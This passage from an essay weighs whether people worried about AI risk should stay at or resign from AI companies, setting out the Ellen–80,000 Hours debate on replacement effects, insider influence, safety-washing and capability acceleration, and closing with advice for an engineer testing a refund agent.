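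Robinson's resignation has had no visible effect on a product. This is unsurprising because OpenAI can delete a contract clause in a day but can't easily announce that it has become more careful. Alex Turner proposed a specific alternative when resigning over Google's Pentagon agreement, but that didn't change the agreement either. A public resignation may still influence legislators, job applicants or former colleagues, but such effects are slow and hard to trace to one person.

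### The argument over staying

Many people who share Robinson's worries have stayed at their companies. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about whether those employees should stay. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists some jobs at frontier developers on its job board. Remmelt Ellen criticised this in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, and an 80,000 Hours staff member replied below the post.

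80,000 Hours thinks many roles at these companies could mainly reduce risk. Safety researchers there can work with the strongest models and excellent colleagues, and a careful company at the front of the field might help prevent a catastrophe. The staff member added that even a role outside safety can be the best career step for some people. But 80,000 Hours also advises enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and thinks the decision depends on the person and the role. Ellen thinks even technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does more harm than good on average.

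Their disagreement comes down to four premises, and evidence could settle some of them much better than others.

### Would a replacement care less about safety?

One reader of Ellen's post argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety to do the same work.

Ellen replied that treating this as an individual decision is limiting. If many advisers and applicants publicly refused to support these companies, they would draw attention to the harm in a way one person can't. The replacement argument also reduces the credit an employee can take for her good work, since a replacement would have done some of it too.

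Suppose the refund-agent engineer's tests prevent $50,000 of fraud a year, and a replacement's would prevent $30,000. By staying, she prevents an extra $20,000. But suppose she is also a better programmer, and her work lets the firm sell the agent to more shops, where fraudsters take an extra $25,000. Her staying then increases fraud by $5,000 overall, although the extra shops may still be glad to have the agent.

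Researchers could test this premise fairly well. Engineers often leave for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a partner's new job in another city. A large company could compare teams that lose an engineer this way with similar teams that don't, and check whether they start fixing a smaller share of serious problems before launch. No company appears to have published such a comparison. For now, the premise is most plausible where few applicants care about safety and least plausible on a safety team, where most applicants presumably do.

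### Do insiders change decisions?

The reader also argued that beliefs spread within an organisation, so a company with persuasive staff who warn of danger will end up more cautious than one without them. The reader thought colleagues may even take an ordinary engineer's warning more seriously than a safety researcher's, because they expect safety staff to worry.

Ellen objected that managers can reassign employees to work they never agreed to do, and that working long hours among well-paid colleagues affects employees' judgement. Employees who stay may also save their objections for a crisis that never clearly arrives.

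This premise has the most evidence, but the evidence is mixed. Responsible-AI staff have won reviews, tests and some product changes, but even well-known researchers at OpenAI and Google have failed when senior managers wanted something else. A company could learn much more from its own records if it counted how often insiders asked for a change and how often they got it.

An employee who stays can also blow the whistle later. That option is less useful than it seems if the company shows its most worrying results only to senior people, or if a whistleblower loses access after the first report. Waiting for certainty may also delay a report too long, but a report based on general unease may not meet the legal standard of a specific and substantial danger.

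### Does their presence make the company look safer than it is?

Ellen calls this safety-washing. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to the public. Someone else asked 80,000 Hours whether its job board makes these companies look more ethical, given the nonprofit's reputation for wanting to do good. The reader who made the replacement argument accepted that safety-washing happens, but expected it to continue slightly less effectively without the careful employees.

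Robinson's old job shows why this is hard to judge. A safety report tells outsiders about a model's weaknesses, but it can also reassure them that someone competent has checked the model. Robinson's reputation for competence also made his resignation newsworthy. An insider who makes a company more credible can become a credible critic after leaving, unless a contract forbids it.

An experiment could measure part of the effect. Researchers could show job applicants or business customers one of two descriptions of a company, identical except that one mentions a respected safety team, and ask whether they would work there or buy its product. But the experiment couldn't show whether the added trust did any harm, because that depends on whether the company deserves it.

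### Does their work speed up risky products?

Methods for making AI safer often make it more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make models follow human intentions. The method then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Ellen expects other safety research to help companies sell more powerful systems in the same way.

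80,000 Hours has argued that the line between safety work and work on a model's abilities is fuzzy, and that some progress in abilities may reduce risk. It has suggested that a careful company that moves quickly might keep less careful ones out. Ellen replied that employees of every competing company can use that argument to justify moving faster. Her reply is strong because the argument can hold for at most a few of the companies whose staff believe it.

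Safety jobs differ a great deal in how much they speed up AI development. Protecting a model from thieves probably does little to speed up the next one, whereas making it better at following instructions probably does more. Researchers can trace which safety methods end up in products and estimate how much time those methods saved. But no study can yet show whether a faster launch makes a catastrophe more likely, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. People also disagree about values, and some would refuse harmful work even if they were sure somebody else would do it.

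### Leaving an ordinary firm

The refund-agent engineer has an easier decision than a researcher at a frontier developer. Few customers choose the product because she works there, and her tests don't speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Her decision depends mostly on whether she still gets things fixed and whether her replacement would try to. She has a good reason to stay if she has won a refund cap this year and expects to get the attack test into next year's plan. But if she has won nothing in two years, the firm is using her skills and ignoring her judgement, and she could probably do more good elsewhere.

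An engineer should decide early what would make her resign, because a pay rise or loyalty to her team could easily change her mind later. Being told to hide a failed test from customers would be a sensible condition to set. If that happens, she should speak to a lawyer before resigning, since the law may protect her if she reports it, and she may have a stronger claim if the firm fires her for reporting it than if she resigns.

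If an engineer resigns over a lawful practice, her departure is unlikely to make the news, so the firm will learn only what she tells it. She can give her reasons in writing to someone above the manager who refused her, and use her last weeks to find a colleague who will keep the attack test up to date.
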